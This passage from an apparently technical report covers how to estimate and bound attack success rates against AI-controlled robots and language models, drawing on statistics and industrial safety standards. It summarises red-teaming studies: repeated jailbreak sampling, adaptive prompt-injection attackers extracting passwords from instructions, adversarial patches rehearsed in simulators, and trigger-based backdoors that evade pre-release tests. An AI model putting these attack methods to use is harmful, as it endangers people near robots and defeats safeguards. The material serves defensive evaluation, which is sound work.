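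For a developer, this means that the average rate per attempt is not enough to predict what a patient attacker will achieve. The spread between scenarios is needed as well. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn that spread into a forecast. They fit a curve, the beta distribution, to the success rates of the individual prompts. For a large number of attempts N, it leads to:

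ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

C and α come from the fitted curve. A small α means that many prompts have a very low chance of success. If α is 0.25, an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts still fails on 56% of the prompts that had failed before. From 100 attempts per prompt, the method predicted the rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Feng and colleagues also found that an attack which makes small random changes to the text was weaker than another attack at one attempt but stronger by the fifteenth. A tester who ranks attacks by their first attempt can therefore choose one that is weaker over repeated attempts.

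The forecast assumes that the attempts really differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a hundred attempts that used a fixed prompt on a model set to give the same answer every time, so only small irregularities in the server's processing made the attempts differ. Holding the same poster in front of the same robot from the same spot a hundred times would be much the same mistake. But if a model's answers vary randomly, even an unchanged request can eventually work. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old model, 100 times without any jailbreak. By the stricter of their measures, half of the requests got a harmful answer at least once.

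Against an adaptive attacker, p itself can change. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against an attacker that evolved its prompts, ten per round, to extract passwords from a model's instructions. The defences that relied on the model lasted between 39 and 277 rounds, and then each failed within a single round. None had failed completely after 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, so a tester who stopped there would have been far too optimistic. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells such testing, but the pattern is plausible because the attacker was learning in the rounds before each defence failed.

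Adaptive attackers can learn quickly. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Adaptive attacks that worked usually did so within the first one or two revisions, and further revisions added little. Static templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts per model. There is no general rule for converting a success rate per attempt into a success rate for an adaptive attacker's whole campaign, so a tester would have to run the campaign to measure it.

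### Rehearsed attacks on robots

Anthropic considers Shade, its test attacker, stronger than real attackers, and calls the test's assumptions "a deliberately permissive threat model". Shade can optimise its attacks on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and each extra attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. Anthropic treats Shade's results as a stress test and does not expect real attackers to do as well.

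Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* argues for using strong attackers anyway, because weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is. The two positions are compatible, since a strong attacker is the right choice for testing what a system can withstand, even though the results poorly predict what will happen on an average day.

Anthropic's point about detection is more convincing for a robot in a public place than for software. At one minute per attempt, an attacker would have to stand in front of a delivery robot for more than three hours to make 200 attempts. Passers-by would see the attacker, the robot's cameras would record the attempts, and the operator could stop the machine. But the owner of a household robot can try jailbreaks in private for months.

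An outsider can also practise elsewhere. Anyone can buy a second robot of the same type, or download the weights of many robot control models and run them in a simulator. If the model runs on the robot itself, the maker may never see the failed attempts. After enough practice, the attacker needs only one attempt in public, which makes the detection argument much weaker. In that case, k should include the practice attempts.

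Researchers have shown that rehearsing an attack in a simulator can work. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed the surface pattern of a small ball to confuse robot arms that see it. They needed only the outputs of two vision-language-action models, not their inner workings. A program changed the pattern slightly, ran the simulated robot, kept changes that made the robot do worse, and repeated this 500 times for each combination of model and task. The job took about a week on one graphics processor. In the simulator, the finished ball lowered the robots' task completion rate by an average of 31 to 40 percentage points. It also disrupted a real two-armed robot.

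An attacker can succeed without access to the target model by designing the attack on a related one. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) designed a patch on one open robot model that made that model fail every time in a simulator, and also tried such patches on other simulated models. Patches made with the best earlier method caused failures 37.53% of the time on average when used on other models, so an attack can be much less effective against a model it wasn't designed on. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tested a patch designed without access to the target model. It made a real robot fail in every run, though the test covered only three tasks with a few runs each. The paper also notes that real robots smooth their movements, which can partly compensate for a bad decision by the model.

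All three studies mostly count failed tasks, such as a dropped cup, which do not necessarily endanger anyone. But they do show that an attacker can adapt an attack in private, then use it unchanged on a robot in public. A test can copy that sequence by giving testers a robot identical to the target and a fixed amount of time, perhaps two weeks, to develop their attacks. The testers then try the finished attacks on the target in a room they have not seen before, and count how often the first attempt works.

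### Grades of attacker

Any limit on the attacker, including two weeks, is arbitrary. Security engineers in other industries have had the same problem because they rarely know how often attacks will come, so their standards grade the attacker or the attack instead of relying on attack frequency.

ISO/SAE 21434, the international cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, rates the feasibility of an attack as high, medium, low or very low. One of its methods gives an attack more points the longer it takes, the more expertise, knowledge of the vehicle and specialized equipment it requires, and the harder it is to get access. In the standard's example scale, a total of up to 13 counts as high feasibility and 25 or more as very low. The engineer then combines this rating with the severity of the consequences to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

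Suppose an expert (6 points) needs up to a month (4) and specialised equipment (4) to design a patch to attack a driverless car, using public information (0) and with easy access to the car (1). The total is 15, so the attack's feasibility is rated medium. If somebody then publishes a program that lets a beginner (0) do the same in a day (0) with an ordinary computer (0), the total falls to 1 and the feasibility becomes high, even though the car hasn't changed. AI models are already good at developing attacks, so robot makers should expect such ratings to go out of date quickly and should redo them.

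IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, grades protection by the attacker it should withstand:

| Security level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Deliberate attacks with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to such systems and moderate motivation |
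| 4 | The same, but with extensive resources and high motivation |

The operator divides a plant into zones and sets a target level for each. A zone with a robot arm near people might have a higher target than one with a conveyor belt behind a fence. The levels do not specify success rates, but a tester could report one for each. Copied jailbreaks would roughly correspond to level 2, and an expert who adapts attacks on an identical robot to level 3. A maker could then claim, for example, an attack success rate of 0.1% at level 2 and 10% at level 3. A buyer would learn much more from those two rates than from a single 3%.

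Nuclear security relies on a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. It covers their numbers, weapons, skills and intentions, and whether an employee helps them. The state usually writes it from intelligence and keeps the details secret. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests the guards at each nuclear power plant with a mock attack at least every three years. American plant owners don't have to defend against a foreign army, because that is the government's job. Nobody has settled on a similar limit to a robot maker's responsibility, but a maker can hardly be responsible for stopping every attack that an intelligence service could devise.

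### Estimating the chance of an attack

A design basis threat takes the attack as given. The alternative is to estimate how likely it is. American infrastructure planners have often done this with the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence the resulting damage. An attack success rate would take the place of vulnerability.

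The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised this formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008). One of his objections is that the three quantities are not independent, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose a fleet has 100 delivery robots. Attacks succeed 30% of the time against the ten that run outdated software and never succeed against the other 90, so the average attack success rate is 3%. If 1,000 attacks a year are spread randomly across the fleet, about 30 succeed. If the attackers find out which ten are weak and attack only those, about 300 succeed, but multiplying the number of attacks by the average rate still gives 30.

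Cox also objects that the threat number is subjective and that it changes with the defence. An intelligent attacker looks at what the defender has protected and attacks something else, so a probability estimated before the protection was in place is no longer valid. He recommends modelling the attacker's decisions instead. The defender compares possible protections, works out the attacker's best response to each, and picks the one that leaves the least damage. For the fleet, that would mean updating the ten weak robots first, even though the average rate of 3% doesn't show that they are weaker than the rest.

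Barry Ezell and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010) that estimates of the probability of an attack remain useful alongside other methods. Money for protection is limited, and someone who refuses to estimate that probability has to treat a robot arm in a locked factory the same as a robot on a city pavement. Even assuming that an attack will happen involves some judgment of likelihood. The people who write a design basis threat, for example, leave out foreign armies partly because they think such an attack is unlikely.

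How reliably an operator can estimate the frequency of attacks depends on the attacker. People shout instructions at delivery robots for fun often enough for the operator to count the attempts, and last month's count is a fair guide to next month's. The operator has no such count for an expert who prepares one attack on a whole fleet, so it is safer to assume that the attack will happen and measure the results. Even the count of casual attacks is reliable only while those attackers know nothing better than shouting. If the expert posts a working attack online, thousands of people can copy it the next day.

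## How many tests does it take to show that a rate is low?

In July 2026, Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 5 resists prompt injection while using a web browser. With the strongest safeguards on, attacks succeeded in 0 of 129 scenarios, compared with 11 of 129 without them. Even when every attack in a test fails, the true success rate can be well above zero. How far above depends first on the number of tests.

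### The rule of three

If trials are independent and each has the same chance p of a successful attack, the chance of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)^n. With a true rate of 1%, 129 trials would produce no successful attacks 27% of the time, so that result is weak evidence against a 1% rate. With a true rate of 5%, it would happen about 0.1% of the time.

By convention, testers look for the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

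(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is a 95% upper confidence limit. For the browser test, the limit is 3 ÷ 129, or about 2.3%. No successes in 36 trials would allow a true rate of up to about 8%, and RoboGuard's test on the physical Jackal robot recorded no successful attacks in only 35 trials. The 95% means that a tester who always uses this method will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular system's rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

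Successful attacks raise the upper limit on the true rate. With one success in n tests, the limit is roughly 4.7 ÷ n, and with five it is 10.5 ÷ n. RoboPAIR got past RoboGuard in about 5 of 210 simulated tests, so the true rate could be about 5%, even though the reported rate is 2.3%.

Solving the equation for n gives the number of trials needed to support a given rate with 95% confidence. The last column assumes one robot running day and night at five minutes per trial.

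| Rate to support | Trials, if no attack succeeds | Trials, if one succeeds | Time with no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 10 days |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 28 years |

A robot maker can therefore test a claimed rate of 1% on real hardware over a weekend, and 0.1% in a couple of weeks. Testing a claimed rate of one in a million would require a simulator or a very large number of robots.

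Strictly, these counts hold only for the version tested. Showing that an update has not raised the rate, as the maker may want to do, can take many more trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) calculates how many for a simulated robot task in which the event being counted already happened in 45% of trials without any attack. Ruling out a rise of one percentage point would take about 22,942 trials on average, but the test plan allowed only 40. The number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many trials. The same formula gives about 2,400 trials for ruling out a rise from 2% to 3%, which are rates closer to those of a well-defended robot.

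### Trials that count for less

All these figures assume independent trials. Trials in the same scenario share a room, a set of objects and an attacker's goal, and a guard that recognises the danger once will usually recognise it again. The correlation ρ measures this on a scale from 0, where trials in one scenario are no more alike than trials in different ones, to 1, where they always have the same result. With n trials in all and m in each scenario:

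effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If a tester runs 50 trials in each of 20 scenarios, and outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 93 independent trials (1,000 ÷ 10.8). If no attack succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is 3.2%, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 independent trials would give. More trials in the same 20 scenarios would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 100, so the tester would do better to build new scenarios.

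RoboGuard's 210 simulated tests per attack covered only seven harmful behaviours. If the correlation between tests of one behaviour were the same 0.2, they would give about as much information as 31 independent tests.

Anthropic made ten attempts in each browser scenario, or 1,290 in all. Applying the rule of three to attempts would give a limit of 0.23%, which is too optimistic because attempts in the same scenario are not independent. In the run without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance, the successes would have been spread over about 40 scenarios, but they all fell in 11. The limit of 2.3%, based on scenarios, is safer, and it applies to the ASR after ten attempts.

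Successes clustered even more when Opus 5 was tested operating a computer through its screen. With extended reasoning on and the extra safeguards off, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The rate across scenarios is much less certain than the rate across attempts, because success in 1 of 14 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of about 30%.

If no attack succeeds in a test, the results can't show how correlated the attempts are, so the tester has to estimate the correlation from a run with the defences off or assume a value. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that when an assessor doubts that tests are independent, their confidence in the software can eventually fall as failure-free tests accumulate. Presumably the assessor begins to suspect that a very long run without failures is one test repeated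 many times.

The grader is another source of error. With thousands of trials, a program or an AI model usually decides whether each attack succeeded. If it wrongly reports a success in a fraction f of the failed attacks, and misses a fraction s of the real successes, then:

measured rate = p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × f

If the true rate is 0.1% and the grader misjudges 1% of both successes and failures, 10,000 trials will produce about 10 real successes and 100 false ones, for a measured rate of 1.1%. A perfectly safe robot would score 1.0%, so the two would be hard to distinguish. People can correct much of this error by reviewing the 110 flagged trials, but missed successes are harder to find among the 9,890 apparent failures. In a test that records no successes, missed successes are the only grading error that matters. If the browser grader had missed a fifth of real successes, the limit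 of 2.3% would rise to 2.9%. Anthropic reduced this risk by having a program inside each browser environment check whether the injection had taken effect.

Looking back over 20 years of work on software reliability in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that simulation on faster computers had made very long test runs feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and whatever judges the results are accurate. For a robot, the test equipment includes the simulator, and a simulator that models the grip of a wet hand incorrectly will repeat that error in all three million trials.

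The hardest assumption to defend is that the tests are a random sample of future attacks. Professional testers wrote the browser attacks, and Anthropic selected environments in which the model always saw the attack, so the tests were probably harsher than what most users will face. But an adaptive attacker looks for attacks the test left out, and someone may invent a new technique after the test. The 2.3% limit therefore applies only to attacks like the ones tested. A larger test of the same kind would lower the limit without making the sample more representative.

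### The classical results on very low rates

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when software began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

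Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut called a "reliability growth model." As programmers remove bugs one by one, the failure rate falls, and the model extends this trend to predict the rate after the latest fix. This helps only once enough bugs are gone. For six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

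Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean test says about the future. For an assessor with no prior opinion about the system, the chance that it survives another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If its maker has no other grounds for confidence, a system that has run without failure has an even chance of running for as long again without failing. By the same reasoning, a robot that has resisted 1,000 attacks has about an even chance of resisting the next 1,000. A delivery robot that passers-by try to manipulate twenty times a day would face 1,000 attempts in 50 days, and a fleet of 100 such robots would face them in half a day.

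An assessor may have grounds for confidence before testing begins, but Littlewood and Strigini showed that those grounds would have to be strong. After 1,000 hours without failure, an assessor can conclude that the system will probably run for a million only if they thought the chances of that were nearly even before the test. A good record with earlier products adds only a little confidence. If a company's previous eight systems all met the requirement, the estimated chance that the ninth will is still only 9 in 10.

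The best-known version of this calculation is for driverless cars, in *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Some deaths will happen, though, and estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

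A fleet big enough to drive 275 million miles quickly is in practice already deployed. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety before release. In December 2025, Strigini defended their reasoning in a mailing-list thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, for cases where the distance driven is the only evidence.

An attack success rate doesn't need to be as low as a rate of deaths per mile, because most miles and hours pass without an attack. The classical results rule out using tests to demonstrate a rate of one in a billion, but not a rate of 1% or 0.1%. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4, the strictest of its four reliability grades, but also notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

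### Adding evidence from the design

Makers usually know more about a machine than its test results show. They may have proved that part of it works, or built it around a component with a long record. Conservative Bayesian inference takes this knowledge into account without exaggerating it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied it to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

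Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Few engineers could justify one, and when the test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's exact shape. Zhao and colleagues ask only for a target failure rate ε and the engineer's confidence θ that the car already meets it. Many prior distributions fit those two numbers, and the method uses the one that gives the worst result for the car.

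When no failures occur, the worst case has only two possibilities. With probability θ the true rate is exactly ε, and otherwise it is just above the rate p that the maker wants to claim. After n clean trials, the confidence in p is:

θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Zhao and colleagues set a target for self-driving cars of being 100 times safer than human drivers. They then calculated how many miles a car would have to drive without a death to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The last column below applies the same formula to attacks, for a claimed rate of 0.1% and a target of 0.01%. All figures are for 95% confidence.

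| Confidence in the target before testing | Miles without a death | Attacks without a success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | about 830 |
| Not used (classical method) | 275 million | 2,995 |
| 10% | 476 million | about 5,700 |

Good design evidence cuts the required testing by almost three quarters, but weak evidence makes it longer than the classical method requires. The method that uses design evidence also cannot support a claim stricter than the target, however much testing is done.

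The saving depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. A robot's speed limiter is similar. But a verified speed limiter is evidence about how often an attack produces a dangerously fast movement, not about how often a jailbreak gets a harmful plan accepted. RoboGuard has the same gap, because its developers' proof covers only the last step, not the language model that writes the constraints.

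Makers can also point to several layers of defence. Anthropic's browser safeguards combine the probes described earlier with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and Anthropic says the two fail independently. If each missed 1% of attacks and their failures were independent, only one attack in 10,000 would get past both. But in older experiments, separately written versions of the same program failed together more often than independence predicts. This was partly because some inputs are hard for every version, and an attacker will look for those inputs. Butler and Finelli add that testers can't show by experiment that failures are independent at very low failure rates, because that would take as many tests as measuring the failure rate of the whole system.

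Bev Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a way around this for a complex system backed by a very simple one. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that this arrangement gives a formula any engineer can calculate. The probability that both parts fail on a given demand is at most the failure rate of the complex part times the probability that the simple part is imperfect, meaning that it can fail at its task. If the AI model lets through 1% of attacks and engineers are 99% sure that a mechanical force limit is perfect, the probability that both fail is at most one in 10,000, without any assumption that they fail independently. This works only if the backup is simple enough to justify 99% confidence that it is perfect, and no language model currently is.

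### Forecasting from attacks that failed

A pass or fail result discards information, because an attack that failed in a test may still have had a one in a thousand chance of working. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these underlying probabilities to predict how a model will behave when it receives far more requests than it did in testing.

They first estimate each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the harmful output. They do this by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. Then they fit a line to the ten highest values to show how the maximum grows with the number of requests. This method predicts the effect of adding more requests, whereas Feng and colleagues' method, described earlier, predicts the effect of making more attempts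 with the same ones.

For example, suppose the most effective of 100 attacks has a 0.01% chance of working and the most effective of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. As powers of ten, these are 10^−4 and 10^−3, so the exponent shrinks to three quarters of its size. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of attacks. The exponent is then −2.25 for 10,000 attacks and about −1.69 for 100,000, or chances of about 0.6% and 2%. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 attacks once would probably have seen none of them work.

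Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models with requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all test sizes, forecasts for the most effective request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. An error of up to a factor of ten is large for a deployment decision, but a test of 900 requests with no successful attacks would have given no warning.

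This method looks feasible for a robot's planner, because a tester can sample the planner's text output thousands of times without moving the robot. It is less suitable for a guard that checks plans against fixed rules, because if the guard gives the same verdict every time for a given plan, there are no intermediate probabilities to extrapolate from.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measures how often a model gives rare harmful answers by steering it towards them, then correcting the count for how much more likely the steering made them. This method, called importance sampling, needs far fewer samples than waiting for the harmful answers to occur naturally.

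Jones and colleagues assume that requests after release come from the same source as the test requests, and that attackers don't adapt. They suggest running the forecast continuously on real use, which would reveal a change in the requests as it happened.

### Continuing the count after release

Singh proves that no test that ends before release, including the methods here, can bound the harm from an attacker who stays inactive until then. An attacker can do this with a backdoor that waits for a trigger. The maker therefore has to keep watching the robots after release, or restrict what an attacker can do to them later.

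One form of monitoring after release also adds to the statistical evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a maker releases vehicles in stages. At each stage, conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower bound on the probability that the next period will pass without a failure. The first period is short, and operation without failures justifies longer ones. Other work reuses evidence from before a software update, assuming that the update made the vehicle no worse.

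A period without a successful attack is evidence of a low attack success rate only if someone was attacking. Ten robots that work in a quiet warehouse for a year might not be attacked, in which case their clean record would not lower the upper limit on the attack success rate.

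## How do safety standards decide which risks are acceptable?

A robot maker can run enough tests to be confident that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed and still not know whether 1% is low enough. Engineers face the same kind of question about faults in railway signals, chemical plants and aircraft. Their safety standards set limits on deaths or dangerous failures but never on attacks, so robot makers have to work out an acceptable attack success rate from those limits.

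### From a hazard to a reliability target

Many of these standards derive from IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Engineers list a machine's hazards, estimate how often each would hurt somebody without protection, and compare the result with a tolerable level. If the risk is too high, they first try to change the design, for instance by fitting a weaker motor. Then they add guards and protective devices, and finally warnings to the user.

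A protective device performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when someone opens the gate to its cell. The further the unprotected risk is above the tolerable level, the more reliable the function has to be. IEC 61508 grades this reliability in four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10^−6 to 10^−5 |
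| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10^−7 to 10^−6 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10^−8 to 10^−7 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10^−9 to 10^−8 |

The middle column is for functions that the machine needs at most once a year, and the last column is for functions that it needs more often or all the time. A function with a rate of 10^−5 per hour fails dangerously about once in 11 years of nonstop running, and one with a rate of 10^−8 does so about once in 11,400 years.

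Engineers often determine the required level using layers of protection analysis, which the chemical industry developed in the 1990s. In a hypothetical example, the control software of a large robot arm occasionally swings the arm at full speed into a space where one person works.

1. The engineers expect such a swing once in two years, or 0.5 times a year.
2. The worker is within reach 20% of the time, and a blow would be fatal in 20% of cases. Without protection, the worker's risk of death is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 a year.
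3. A mechanical speed limiter fails to act one time in ten. With the limiter, the risk is 0.002 a year.
4. The company tolerates a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year from this hazard. Dividing 0.00001 by 0.002 gives 0.005.

The last protective layer, a scanner that stops the arm when it detects a person, may therefore fail at most 0.5% of the times it is needed, which falls within SIL 2.

An attacker can make this calculation wrong without breaking any of the layers. If someone finds a way to trigger the swing and does it once a week, the number of swings rises from 0.5 to 52 a year, and the worker's risk of death rises to about 1 in 960 a year, even if the limiter and the scanner are as reliable as before. Under this method, a layer also counts only if it is independent of the cause and of the other layers. A software speed limit may not be independent, because the attacker who sends the dangerous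 command might also be able to change the limit.

A guard's attack success rate is not enough to determine its SIL. A guard that lets through 3% of attacks would fail 0.025 times an hour on the delivery robot that people attack twenty times a day. The last column of the SIL table applies to that robot, and the failure rate is 2,500 times the column's limit for SIL 1 if every failure is dangerous. The middle column applies to the factory arm that someone attacks once in ten years, and 3% is within its range for SIL 1. But the guard still wouldn't qualify for SIL 1, because of the way software fails.

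### Grades for cars and robots

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, covers faults in a vehicle's electronics. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that engineers grade each hazard by severity, exposure, and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries are likely), exposure from E0 to E4 (the dangerous situation is common), and controllability from C0 to C3 (people can hardly prevent the harm). For collisions, engineers can estimate severity from crash statistics and the change in speed.

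The three grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). If none of the grades is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D (the strictest level), 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough. The loss of all brakes is typically ASIL D, and the loss of the rear brakes alone is C.

Exposure and controllability are both hard to rate for physical agents under attack. A fault that is deadly only in a very rare situation might get S3, E1 and C3, for a total of 7 and the mildest level. But an attacker can wait for that situation to trigger the fault, so the hazard should be rated as if exposure were E4, which makes it ASIL D. Controllability normally depends on the driver, and a driverless car has none. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen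 and colleagues (2023) suggest counting the system's own ability to avoid harm instead. That is reasonable for a sensor fault, but much less so if an attacker controls the system.

For machinery, ISO 13849 uses performance levels from a to e. The engineer determines the required level by considering whether the injury would be serious, whether people are often exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. If the injury would be serious and people are often exposed, the safety function needs level d if they could escape, or level e if they could hardly do so. Level d allows between 10^−7 and 10^−6 dangerous failures per hour, the same as SIL 2.

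ISO 10218 applies these levels to industrial robots and does not cover household robots. By default, its 2011 edition required level d and a design in which no single fault disables the safety function. The 2025 edition sets out the requirements more explicitly and sorts robots into two classes by mass, force and speed. It also incorporates the rules in ISO/TS 15066 for robots that work beside people, which *ANNIE* used to define a successful attack. The performance levels apply to functions such as the emergency stop and speed monitoring. A maker can therefore meet them even if anybody can jailbreak the robot's planner, as long as those functions still work.

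### Who chose the tolerable level?

In the robot arm example, the company chose 1 in 100,000 itself. Standards usually leave this choice open. ISO 21448, a newer standard for cars, lists several principles that a maker may use (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, 2025). One difficulty is that the criteria come in different forms, such as deaths per year or a favourable balance of risks (*Risk Management Core*, 2023). The table converts them to deaths per hour, assuming for the yearly limits that a person spends 2,000 hours a year near the machine.

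| Criterion | Origin | Limit | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | Britain | Workers: at most 1 in 1,000 a year | 5 × 10^−7 |
| | | Public: at most 1 in 10,000 a year | 5 × 10^−8 |
| | | Broadly acceptable: 1 in a million a year | 5 × 10^−10 |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Germany | 1 in 100,000 a year | 5 × 10^−9 |
| No worse than the old system | France | Whatever the old system achieved | Varies |
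| Safer than a human driver | Germany | In the US, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 2.7 × 10^−7 at 25 mph |
| Aircraft systems | International | One in a billion per flight hour, for each type of failure | 10^−9 |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. The British limits and the endogenous mortality criterion limit the risk to one individual, the driving figure covers all deaths, and the aviation figure covers catastrophic failures, each of which may kill hundreds of people. But the British figures alone differ by as much as a factor of 1,000, so the choice of criterion can matter more than a tenfold improvement in a robot's defences.

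The principle that risks should be **as low as reasonably practicable** goes back to a 1949 judgment of the English Court of Appeal, quoted in *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* (2017). An employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses numerical limits for the yearly risk of death. Risks above the upper limit of 1 in 1,000 are unacceptable whatever the benefits, and those below 1 in a million generally need no further action beyond what is reasonably practicable. In between, the employer has to keep reducing the risk until the next precaution would cost too much. According to the consultancy Risktec, the upper limit was roughly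 the risk that workers in the most dangerous jobs already faced when HSE first used it. HSE chose 1 in a million because it is tiny beside the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

The upper limits on risk apply whatever the cost of meeting them, which partly answers the objection that weighing lives against costs lets a company keep almost any risk that is expensive to remove. But HSE admits that these limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000, the risk of death for British construction workers was 1 in 21,438 a year, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. The duty to take every reasonable precaution usually decides whether a risk is acceptable. For a robot, that duty makes a residual attack success rate of 3% unacceptable if a cheap guard would reduce it to 1%, even if the risk of death at 3% is already well under the limit. HSE (2025) is reviewing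 its guidance for inspectors on this duty but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

German railway engineers based the **minimum endogenous mortality** standard on the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children and young teenagers, which they took to be 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add at most one twentieth of that rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Like the British limits, this limit caps the risk to an individual, as Global Railway Review explains. The one-twentieth share assumes that nobody is exposed to more than about 20 such systems. Someone who lives with a household robot, rides in driverless cars and passes delivery robots every day may be exposed to several new ones at once. A regulator could treat all robots as one system with one allowance, but each maker's share would then depend on how many robots its competitors sell.

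The French rule *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), which comes from railways and metros, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The new system can be worse in one respect if it makes up for that in another. An old factory robot that repeats a fixed program can't be jailbroken, so a new one with a language model would have to prevent enough ordinary accidents to compensate for the attacks. The rule assumes that the old system was safe enough, and *Is it safe enough?* (2014) finds the same assumption in European railway regulation. A humanoid in a private home also has no predecessor to compare it with. The European railway rules also accept established codes of practice or an explicit estimate of the risk in place of a comparison with an older system.

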